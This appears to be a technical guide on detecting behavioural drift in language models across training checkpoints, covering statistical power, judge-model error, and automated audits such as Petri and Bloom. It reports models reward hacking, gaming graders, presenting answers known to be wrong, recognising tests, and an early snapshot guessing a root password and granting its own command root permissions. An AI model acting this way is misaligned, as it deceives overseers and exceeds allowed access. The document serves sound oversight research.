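The two Olmo 7B runs had rates of 65% and 39% on the framing test, which shows how much seeds can matter. The average is 52%, but with only two runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average of all such runs is plus or minus 165 percentage points, which includes every possible rate. With five runs that varied as much, it would be about plus or minus 23 points. Few developers can afford to repeat a large production run five times, but they can repeat a smaller version and report the result for every seed.

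The limits of a single run matter less for monitoring. A developer checking whether the current model has started to flatter people needs an accurate rate for that model, even if another seed would have behaved differently. Repeated runs are necessary for claims about causes, such as whether a particular reward tends to produce flattery.

### Designing the measurements

Every checkpoint should receive the same probe prompts, system prompt and sampling settings, and the probe prompts should stay out of the training data. If the probe prompts change partway through a run, a switch to harder questions can look like worse behaviour. Using the same prompts also lets the developer compare checkpoints one prompt at a time.

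Sampling several responses per prompt shows whether a behaviour is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of responses to 100 prompts. It might appear 5% of the time on every prompt, or every time on five prompts and never on the rest. With one response per prompt, both patterns give about five cases and look the same. With 20 responses per prompt, the second pattern is obvious, and it suggests a trigger that the developer can look for.

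Measuring a separate rate for each condition can reveal a large change that an average over all prompts would hide, as it would have done with the goblins. Separate rates can also distinguish what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B after fine-tuning on examples of cheating. When asked to cheat, each model found about 35% of the exploits in a new set. The difference between them appeared only when they were not asked, with GPT-OSS still cheating in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

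The average of a measurement can stay the same while its distribution changes. Suppose every response is 300 words long at the start of a run. Later, 95% of responses are 250 words long and 5% are 1,250. The average is still 300, but one response in 20 is now about four times as long. A histogram or the 99th percentile would show this change.

In an earlier experiment, EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning and scored each program with two checkers, one flawed and one secure. It measured cheating as the difference between the two rewards. This difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker had missed.

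This kind of error can hide a real change as well as exaggerate one. If honest bugs fall from 6% of programs to 2% as the model improves, while cheating rises from 1% to 5%, a detector that counts both will show a steady 7%. Reading a sample of the flagged responses at several checkpoints would expose the problem. Simple text searches need the same check. AISI used one to find reasoning that mentioned cheating, but in some runs Olmo 32B cheated without mentioning it.

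If the budget allows, a developer can do a control run that repeats the training without the suspected cause, as AISI did when it disabled the exploits. The o3 study used the pairs that excluded the grader as a cheaper substitute. If the gaps in those pairs had grown as much as the gaps in pairs that included the grader, the likely explanation would have been a general change in how the model responded to the documents.

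Like the approval rules, these measurements all require someone to have defined the behaviour. Automated audits search for behaviours that nobody has listed. Developers can also save every response to the probe set with its prompt and checkpoint number, so that if someone notices an odd habit months later, they can count it in the saved responses and see when it began. This works only if the prompts gave the habit a chance to appear, so a probe set should include many ordinary requests as well as tests for known faults.

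## How small a change behavioural tests can detect

If a measured behaviour rate stays flat over a training run, either the behaviour has not changed or the test is too imprecise to detect the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an October 2026 preprint by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, measures that imprecision. Kaplan changed two models by controlled amounts and recorded which changes a set of test questions detected.

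Kaplan changed two small open models with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The statistical method needs only the models' answers, so it should also work on reinforcement learning runs, but the size and pattern of the drift may be different there.

### Known doses of harmful advice

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice, from 0% to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same.

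The baseline was the model trained only on correct advice, because even correct advice changed the models. After this training, the share of harmful requests refused fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen without reasoning.

Most of the test questions had nothing to do with medicine. Thirty tested whether the model would decline resources, access or influence that its task did not need (self-interest), and another thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified (oversight). Each of these sixty came in six paraphrases. Another 35 were single harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sorted the answers into categories. Only one category per question counted as aligned, so hedging counted against the model. Drift is the difference between two models' rates of aligned answers.

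The test did detect a large dose of harmful advice. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to 96.6% of the self-interest questions after correct advice and 84.5% after harmful advice, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 17).

### How much the results vary when nothing has changed

Every model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers is sampling noise. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, the self-interest rates from the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, which is the number expected by chance. A developer who runs these questions once on each of two checkpoints should expect gaps of a few points from sampling alone.

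The method comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper added a second null test, using a faster way of generating text that in theory leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. A difference in this test points to a software fault, and the test exposed two during development. The equivalent for a training run would be to save the starting model as if it were a new checkpoint, load it through the usual pipeline and check that its rates stay the same.

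When the judge in the drift study rescored 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the main self-interest comparisons, while randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73% to 96%, so a more consistent judge would have made the test only slightly more sensitive.

Comparing the two models' answers question by question removes some of the noise. For models A and B,

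Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is usually positive because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the gain on two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 coding problems. An unpaired analysis could not reliably tell which run was better. Pairing the problems gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of the usual 1.96, and averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging suits slow drift because neighbouring checkpoints behave almost identically, though it blurs the date of any sudden change. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) generalises the paired test with repeated-measures analysis of variance.

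Answers to six paraphrases of one question are not independent, so Kaplan calculated intervals by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, 10,000 times. Treating the answers as independent would have understated the variance by up to a factor of three. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, resamples in the same way when a model has answered one question repeatedly.

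That factor affects whether a developer should add questions or collect more answers to each one. Each self-interest question produced 12 pairs of answers, from six paraphrases and two samples. If any two pairs for the same question have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 11ρ, so a factor of three implies a ρ of about 0.18. Doubling the answers per question would then shrink the standard error by only 7%, compared with 29% for doubling the questions. But in the comparison at 75% harmful advice with reasoning on, the paraphrases added no variance, so extra answers to the same questions would have helped about as much as new questions.

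### Detection limits and bounds

The table gives the smallest drift, in percentage points, that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% against 0% harmful | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% harmful | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

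The smallest detectable change depends heavily on the model's baseline. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little, while Llama gave it about 63% of the time. Detecting a 5-point drift in Llama, or in Qwen without reasoning, would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

Even a test that can detect a 3-percentage-point change can miss a rare habit. The habit in the running example does not reach 3% of responses until checkpoint 19. Published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. One well-known evaluation uses only eight questions, so it cannot provide thousands of independent answers, however many times each question is repeated.

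When a test finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift could have gone undetected. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. The interval is 90% because the claim involves two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest rate at 75% harmful advice was 1.2 points below the baseline, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. At 25% harmful advice with reasoning off, the rate was 4.7 points below the baseline, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, so the bound is 9.2 points. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a substantial fall remains possible in the second case.

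The 2.9-point bound is probably too tight. The two models in that comparison ran on different server instances, and the unmodified Qwen's readings varied by up to about 3 points between instances. Kaplan also worked out the bounds after the experiments. Developers should decide how much drift is tolerable before testing, or they may be tempted to accept whatever bound the data gives.

### An overall score that did not move

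Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven behavioural dimensions, which also included honesty about errors and holding to a correct answer under pressure. In Qwen with reasoning on, training on harmful advice lowered the overall aligned rate by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, but the rate fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight.

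Averaging explains most of this. If the seven dimensions had equal weight and the other five had not changed, falls of 18 and 16 points would lower the average by about 5 points. The width of the interval implies that the run could reliably detect only an overall fall of at least 7 or 8 points.

The two large falls were uncertain because the largest of seven noisy changes is usually exaggerated, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both dimensions and tested again. The fall in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12, and the fall in oversight from 16 points to less than 3. Only the fall in self-interest persisted when reasoning was turned on.

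### Reasoning on and off

Operators can switch off Qwen's reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan ran the same fine-tuned models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in the self-interest aligned rate from the 0% baseline, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
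| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's drift first became detectable when 90% of the advice in its training data was harmful (95% interval 4 to 14 points). With reasoning off, drift grew steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, and at 75% the interval was 21 to 40 points. Medical answers followed the same pattern. After training on 75% harmful advice, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Llama drifted by 19 points at 75% harmful advice and 31 points at 100%, much as Qwen did without reasoning.

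Most doses had only one training run, so the exact position of the jump at 90% is uncertain. The size of the drift also varied between experiments. Without reasoning, the 75% model drifted by 30 points in the main experiment but by 21 and 23 in two later ones. All three drifts are large, but they differ by up to nine points on the same questions, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

A little reasoning masked most of the drift. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens, the drift at 75% fell from 21 points to 5, even though most of the reasoning was unfinished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or one repeated sentence reduced the drift from 23 points to 15. Having a reasoning phase may therefore matter whatever it contains, but the evidence for the filler's effect is weak.

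One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so training changed direct answers more than answers that follow reasoning. Another is that reasoning brings back behaviour from the model's original safety training. Reasoning also pushed every version towards 100% aligned, which left less room for differences, but this can't account for a 30-point gap. Kaplan found that the model reasoned its way to a misaligned position and then gave an aligned answer in under 2% of replies.

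The first explanation matters most for reinforcement fine-tuning. There, a reasoning model usually reasons before giving the rewarded answer, so training acts directly on answers that follow reasoning. The masking might then be weaker, or a habit might appear with reasoning on and fade with it off. Kaplan suggests fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning, which would test this explanation. Until someone does, probing each checkpoint with reasoning on and off covers both possibilities but takes roughly twice the compute.

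The token limit can also distort the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. The model trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of questions, while the unmodified model almost never did. Longer reasoning seemed to show more drift, so discarding the unfinished replies probably made the models look better. A developer should record the rate of unfinished replies separately, especially if training makes responses longer.

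### Readings of internal activations

Developers who have a model's weights can also measure change in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each of seven traits, Kaplan used published code to find a direction in activation space that separates responses showing the trait from responses that don't. Kaplan then measured how far a fine-tuned model's activations had moved along that direction, averaged over 115 prompts.

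Qwen's reading for power-seeking, the trait closest to self-interest, had made 20% of its full shift at 25% harmful advice, 49% at 50%, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. When the model answered without reasoning, its behavioural drift was also at 71% of its full size at 75% harmful advice. The software takes the readings before any reasoning begins, so they should track direct answers better than reasoned ones. The readings support the conclusion that training had changed the model even where its reasoned answers looked the same.

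The match was looser on Llama. At 75% harmful advice, its power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, but its self-interest drift had reached only 61% of its full size.

A change in the reading can also be harmless. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as the further shift caused by harmful content, but did not make its self-interest answers less aligned. Comparing only with the unmodified model could therefore have raised a false alarm. A reinforcement run would need a control run without the suspected reward. Several control runs would be ideal, because two of Kaplan's runs with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Resampling the prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would be far too narrow.

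### When a judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a drift test doesn't need a judge more capable than the model, because the judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after training. For yes-or-no labels, this is only partly true. Let θ be the true behaviour rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and c its specificity (the share of other responses it correctly leaves unflagged). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the measured rate as

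p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

If s and c are the same for both models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

p₂ − p₁ = (s + c − 1)(θ₂ − θ₁).

A constant rate of false alarms cancels when two checkpoints are compared, but the measured drift is still only the true drift multiplied by s + c − 1 (Youden's J), where s is the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. Kaplan's judge of medical advice flagged 77% of known harmful answers and no correct ones, so J was 0.77. If it was equally accurate on Qwen's answers, the measured 54% of harmful answers at the highest dose corresponds to a true rate of about 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains this correction and gives intervals that account for the uncertainty from estimating s and c with a limited number of human labels.

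If training changes the judge's error rates, the errors don't cancel when checkpoints are compared. Suppose a habit stays at 10% of responses and the judge always catches 90% of cases. Later responses are longer, and those without the habit more often resemble it, so the judge's specificity falls from 99% to 95%. The measured rate then rises from 9.9% to 13.5%, although the habit hasn't become more common. The null test can't reveal this problem, because both of its samples come from the same model and have the same error rates.

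Fiedler found a severe case in a real comparison, where two judges marked biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it about 12 points behind. The judges' J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 22 to 33 points. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model by hand and reporting J separately for each. For a training run, that means labelling answers from at least the starting model and a late checkpoint.

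Kaplan found that the judge adds little noise, based on how consistently one judge repeats its labels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) instead measured how much the result depends on which judge is used. On a safety benchmark scored by three judges, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. If a judge is uniformly stricter on a rating scale, both checkpoints' scores shift equally and the measured drift stays the same. The measured drift does change if a judge is stricter with one checkpoint than another, but Messing's analysis doesn't separate out that effect.

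Kaplan also had a second kind of judge rate the stored answers from one to seven. Its ratings showed nearly all the differences between harmful and correct training that the first judge had found, in the same direction, but not the rise in compliance with harmful requests in Qwen with reasoning on. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both judges could miss the same differences.

### Keeping the judge and the questions fixed

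Switching judges can look like drift even when the judges rank answers similarly. In Kaplan's earlier study, Claude Opus 5 rated answers an average of 0.36 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5 on a seven-point scale, which is more than the 0.3 points the study treated as the smallest important difference. A developer who switched from Sonnet to Opus halfway through a run would record an important decline even if the model had not changed.

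The judge model may change without the developer's knowledge, because a company can update a model and keep the same name. A developer can avoid this risk by using a judge with downloadable weights and saving the weights, the judging prompt and the sampling settings.

If the judge has to change, the developer should rescore the saved answers from every earlier checkpoint and plot only the new scores. Adding a constant to the old scores is not enough, because the difference between the two judges' scores may change as the model's style changes. If the questions change, there are no saved answers to the new ones, so the developer has to load the old weights and generate answers from the starting model and enough later checkpoints to redraw the curve.

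Rerunning the starting model with each new batch of checkpoints would also reveal shifts between server instances, because the starting model's own rate would change.

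## Automated behavioural audits across checkpoints and runs

Fixed questions cover only the situations their writers thought of. In an automated audit, one model holds many conversations with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcripts. The conversations can go in directions nobody planned, which helps researchers find unexpected behaviour but makes checkpoints harder to compare.

### How one audit works

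Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source audit tool that the UK AI Security Institute also uses. A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of a situation to create. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the tool's current documentation, gives the example of a seed about a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it.

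The auditor writes a system prompt for the target, invents any tools the scenario needs and sends the first message. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. The auditor then responds to each of the target's replies, by default for up to 30 turns. If the target urges caution, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a milder request, such as help with planning a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a memory of the abandoned branch.

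The judge then reads the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of several dozen dimensions. In the documentation's example, the Nevada conversation scores 6 for unprompted sycophancy and 1 for awareness of being tested. The judge also scores the audit itself, because auditors sometimes get stuck in a loop or fail to set up the scenario.

Researchers usually read the highest-scoring transcripts. This exposes the judge's false alarms but not the cases it missed, because those have low scores. A developer should therefore also read a random sample of low-scoring transcripts.

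At its launch, Petri had 111 seeds, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor and judge, so each target had 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reported that the company transferred the project in May 2026 to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets users modify the auditor and the target separately.

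Petri searches broadly, while its companion tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour at a time. In four stages, a model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, acts them out with the target and scores the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. The researchers tested 16 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy towards delusional users, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

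### How well the judges and auditors perform

Petri's launch study compared judges with one another but did not report their agreement with people. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85.

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judging prompt by studying those two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

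A rank correlation measures whether the judge puts transcripts in the same order as people do. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low could still have a perfect correlation. The 40 transcripts also covered the full range of scores, and telling a severe case from a harmless one is easier than detecting a slight shift between checkpoints.

The researchers also tested Bloom on ten models, using system prompts to give each one a quirk, such as flattery or a tendency to defend inanimate objects. They hid these prompts from the judge. With 50 conversations per model, Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the same models without the prompt. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a deliberately induced habit, but a habit partway through a training run may be much weaker.

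The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. One of the quirky models became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Three auditors produced a gap of about 6 points out of 10 between its score and the ordinary model's, but GPT-5, using the same scenarios, produced a gap of only 1. In Petri's launch study, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of the audits it ran. Early versions of the auditor tended either to badger the target or to give up after one refusal.

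Some judges favour related models. Anthropic found that GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other models. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more direct test in which judges scored transcripts with and without being told that Claude had written them. The label shifted scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

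A constant bias of this kind cancels out when a developer compares two checkpoints of the same model. A habit that the judge shares with the model is more worrying, because a judge that picked up goblin metaphors from the same training data might not flag them at any checkpoint. Adding a judge from another company would reduce this risk.

### Comparing checkpoints and training runs

To detect drift, the developer can run the same seeds on the starting model, several earlier checkpoints and the current one, using the same auditor, judge and scoring instructions each time. Testing the earlier checkpoints would reveal any improvement that was later lost.

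Anthropic considers Petri's absolute scores rarely useful, because each average includes many seeds that were not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. Differences between models are more informative. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* gives similar advice and recommends rerunning every model if the scoring instructions change.

Changing the seeds causes the same problem. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds to be more realistic, often by placing opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation, among routine material. Several models then acted less on their own initiative, apparently because they missed some of the opportunities.

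This makes old published scores risky baselines. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another third-party summary, lists 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview's audit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports using the same version of the audit, but lists 2,600 sessions and about 1,300 scenarios.

Meridian Labs recommends dropping or rerunning failed audits, since their scores don't reflect the target's behaviour. The developer should still report how many failed at each checkpoint, because if a late checkpoint often writes malformed tool calls, the remaining conversations may not be typical of it.

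Comparing checkpoints shows that a behaviour changed, and a second training run with one reward removed can help explain why. Suppose the average sycophancy score rises from 2.0 to 3.1 in the full run, but only to 2.7 in a run without the reward based on users' ratings. The rise is 0.4 points smaller without that reward, but different random seeds can also produce a difference of this size, so each version of the training needs several runs.

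The amounts of the rise attributed to each reward may not add up to the total. In the invented GPT-4o example, flattery grew only when both reward changes were present, so removing either one would have stopped the growth, and each would appear responsible for all of it.

### When the auditor asks different questions

An auditor chooses each message in response to the target's last answer, so two checkpoints given the same seed soon end up in different conversations. Rollbacks make the comparison even less equal, because the auditor makes more attempts to persuade a checkpoint that refuses at first.

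Suppose the auditor tries up to five branches and stops as soon as the target misbehaves. If the chance of misbehaviour on each branch is p, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^5.

| Chance per branch, early checkpoint | Chance per branch, late checkpoint | Chance within five branches, early | Chance within five branches, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 92% |
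| 50% | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Rollbacks make a rare habit much easier to find, but they can hide the growth of a common one. In the last row, the chance per branch rises by 30 percentage points while the audit result barely changes. Repeating the audit wouldn't correct this. To measure drift, the developer should turn rollbacks off, which the current version of Petri allows, or score only the first branch.

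Repeats do reduce random variation. Let n be the number of seeds and m the number of conversations per seed at each checkpoint. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeats of one seed, and τ the standard deviation of the true change from seed to seed. If both checkpoints use the same seeds, the variance of the average change is

( τ² + 2σ²/m ) / n.

If σ is 2 points and τ is 0.5 (both invented values), an audit with 170 seeds and one conversation per seed can detect a change of about 0.6 points with 80% power. Running five conversations per seed lowers this to 0.3 points. But if only 20 of the seeds can elicit sycophancy, the smallest detectable change in sycophancy is about 0.85 points, even with five conversations per seed.

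An average score can also hide a rare habit. Suppose the habit in the running example raises a conversation's score from 1 to 7. By checkpoint 20, the average has risen by only 0.22 points, too little for even the larger audit to detect reliably. Counting the conversations that score at least 7, as Bloom does, is much more sensitive. Detecting the rise in that rate between the start and checkpoint 20 takes only about 220 conversations from each, and the audit has 850 per checkpoint.

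Replaying saved prompts removes the auditor's influence. Bloom can produce single-message tests, which the developer gives unchanged to every checkpoint. Longer conversations are harder to replay because a saved user message may make no sense if the checkpoint answered the previous one differently. The developer can instead give each checkpoint a saved conversation, including the earlier answers, and ask for only the next reply. This keeps the context identical, but each checkpoint has to continue from answers it might never have given.

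The choice of conversations to replay can make two checkpoints look different when they aren't. Suppose two checkpoints each misbehave 10% of the time on every prompt. A developer saves only the conversations in which the later checkpoint misbehaved, then replays them to the earlier one. The earlier checkpoint misbehaves in 10% of them, compared with 100% for the later checkpoint in the saved transcripts. To avoid this, both checkpoints need to generate new responses, and the saved conversations should come from audits of both. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 audit included continuations of real sessions that had led to reckless behaviour, and the company notes that any bias would be most likely to appear there.

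### Looking for habits nobody has listed

Some of Petri's dimensions cover anything concerning, so a judge can flag behaviour that nobody described in advance. But the judge scores each transcript separately, so it would probably miss the goblins for the same reason people did. Finding such a habit requires comparing two large sets of responses.

Word counts are a simple place to start, and they don't require anyone to guess beforehand which words will differ. Anthropic used them to compare messages from Petri's auditor, which simulates users, with a public collection of human chats. "Curious" was 233 times as common in the auditor's messages, "genuine" 183 times and "philosophical" 112 times. The same comparison between a starting model's responses and a late checkpoint's would probably have put "goblin" near the top of the list of differences.

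Word counts would miss a habit with no fixed wording, such as giving in too easily during an argument. To find such habits, a language model can read two checkpoints' answers to the same prompts and propose differences. A judge then checks fresh responses for each proposed difference, without knowing which checkpoint produced which response. Each proposal must be specific enough to check, such as "agrees after the user repeats an objection". "Feels warmer" is probably too vague.

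Noticing a new habit takes more evidence than measuring a known one. In the running example, the habit appears about seven times in 200 responses from checkpoint 20 and probably not at all in 200 from the starting model, a difference a careful reader could spot. At checkpoint 10, it appears about once in 200 responses, which isn't enough to show a pattern. The cumulative chart described earlier raised an alarm at checkpoint 11, but only because the developer already knew what to count.

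As with the word "goblin", each difference needs to be tested on new responses, not the ones that suggested it. Testing many differences also requires a correction for repeated testing. If a reader model lists 50 possible differences, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.1%, and comparing checkpoint 20 with the start then requires about 480 responses from each.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/50, and accepts the first k proposals. If the five smallest p-values were 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0024, 0.0035 and 0.009, and the rest were much larger, the procedure would accept four proposals and Bonferroni only one. When the tests are independent, the expected share of false findings among the accepted proposals is at most 5%, which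 is a reasonable standard for a list of habits that somebody will investigate further.

Most of the confirmed differences will probably be harmless. Longer answers, more headings and new opening phrases are common after training, and they could easily hide a rarer change that matters. Comparing the current checkpoint with a run that lacked one reward would remove many of these harmless differences, because both runs would share them.

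### What Anthropic has published about training

Developers can also search the responses the model produces during training. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.8, sampling several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training. Tools based on an earlier model, Opus 4.7, summarised the transcripts in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

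The main finding was that the model mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than its predecessors had. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases, it worked out the scoring formula and optimised for it, or presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

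A person who read 500 random episodes would have had only a 39% chance of seeing even one such case, so the large scale of the review was useful. The evidence for an increase is weaker, because Anthropic describes the comparison with earlier models as anecdotal. Running the same tools on saved transcripts from an earlier model's training would have provided a proper baseline. Summaries also tend to omit small details. A summary of a coding session would probably include an attempt to fool a grader but not a passing mention of a goblin.

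The card says users found earlier snapshots (checkpoints) of Opus 4.8 too hesitant and colder in tone. Monitoring of internal use also found one early snapshot trying to guess a system's root password, and another case where the model changed a setting so that its own command would run with root permissions. Without the number of sessions for each snapshot, these incidents don't show whether the behaviour became rarer during training.

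In a narrower check, Anthropic also sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and looked for refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The sample included transcripts from two partly trained snapshots as well as the final model.

The broad audit of Opus 4.8 used two auditors, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to comply with harmful requests, which each ran about 1,300 scenarios. The published results compare Opus 4.8 with other finished models and show broad improvement over Opus 4.7. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports still better scores. Comparing only finished models would miss a problem behaviour that became less common during training and then partly returned.

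Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the Opus 4.8 assessment. The review pointed out that no evaluation had specifically tested whether the model behaved well just to do well in training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be ideal. The review also recommended checking that a claim about transcripts from late in training held for the released checkpoint. Training can continue after a review, so an audit report should identify the exact checkpoint tested.

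OpenAI's account of the goblins, by comparison, only announces new auditing tools.

### Artificial scenarios

Many audit conversations contain signs that they aren't real. Petri's simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real users, and some of its scenarios contained messages dated earlier than the target's training data. These signs make it easier for a checkpoint to recognise a test, which can make misbehaviour appear to decline.

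For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. On Claude models, the classifier and the rewritten seeds together reduced explicit mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone achieved 37.2%, and the seeds alone 21.7%. Anthropic expected unspoken awareness of being tested to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

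Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made coding audits more realistic by giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual deployments. In audits for reward hacking, their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of hacking did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier, less realistic audits, though most of the transcripts evidently still didn't pass for real ones.

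Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside the software that coding agents normally use, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that software's real system prompt and tools. This is useful for a final check. When comparing checkpoints, the developer also has to keep the software version fixed, since an updated system prompt could by itself change the target's behaviour.

Models may also respond to a scenario as though it were a story. In Petri's launch study, some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said the water was safe. The documents also contained messages about keeping the matter quiet, and Anthropic thinks the models were partly playing a role. A rise in whistleblowing between two checkpoints could therefore reflect greater sensitivity to dramatic cues rather than a stronger tendency to report real wrongdoing. Running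 harmless versions of the same scenarios on both checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

### Cost

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* estimates that a full run of the default seeds takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in model fees. With 170 seeds and five repeats, auditing all 40 later checkpoints in the running example would take 34,000 conversations, while auditing only the starting model, four later checkpoints and the end of one control run would take 5,100.

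Human reading is harder to scale. If each transcript is 20,000 tokens long, researchers who read 2% of those 5,100 transcripts would have to read about 1.5 million words. In practice, they will have to rely on the judge's summaries and the passages it cites. Anthropic has the judge extract quotations before writing a summary, which substantially reduced the number of invented details.

Running a fixed set of prompts on every checkpoint and auditing only a few takes fewer resources than auditing them all. If an audit finds a new habit, the developer can add prompts that elicit it and run them on the saved checkpoints between the audited ones to find when the habit began.
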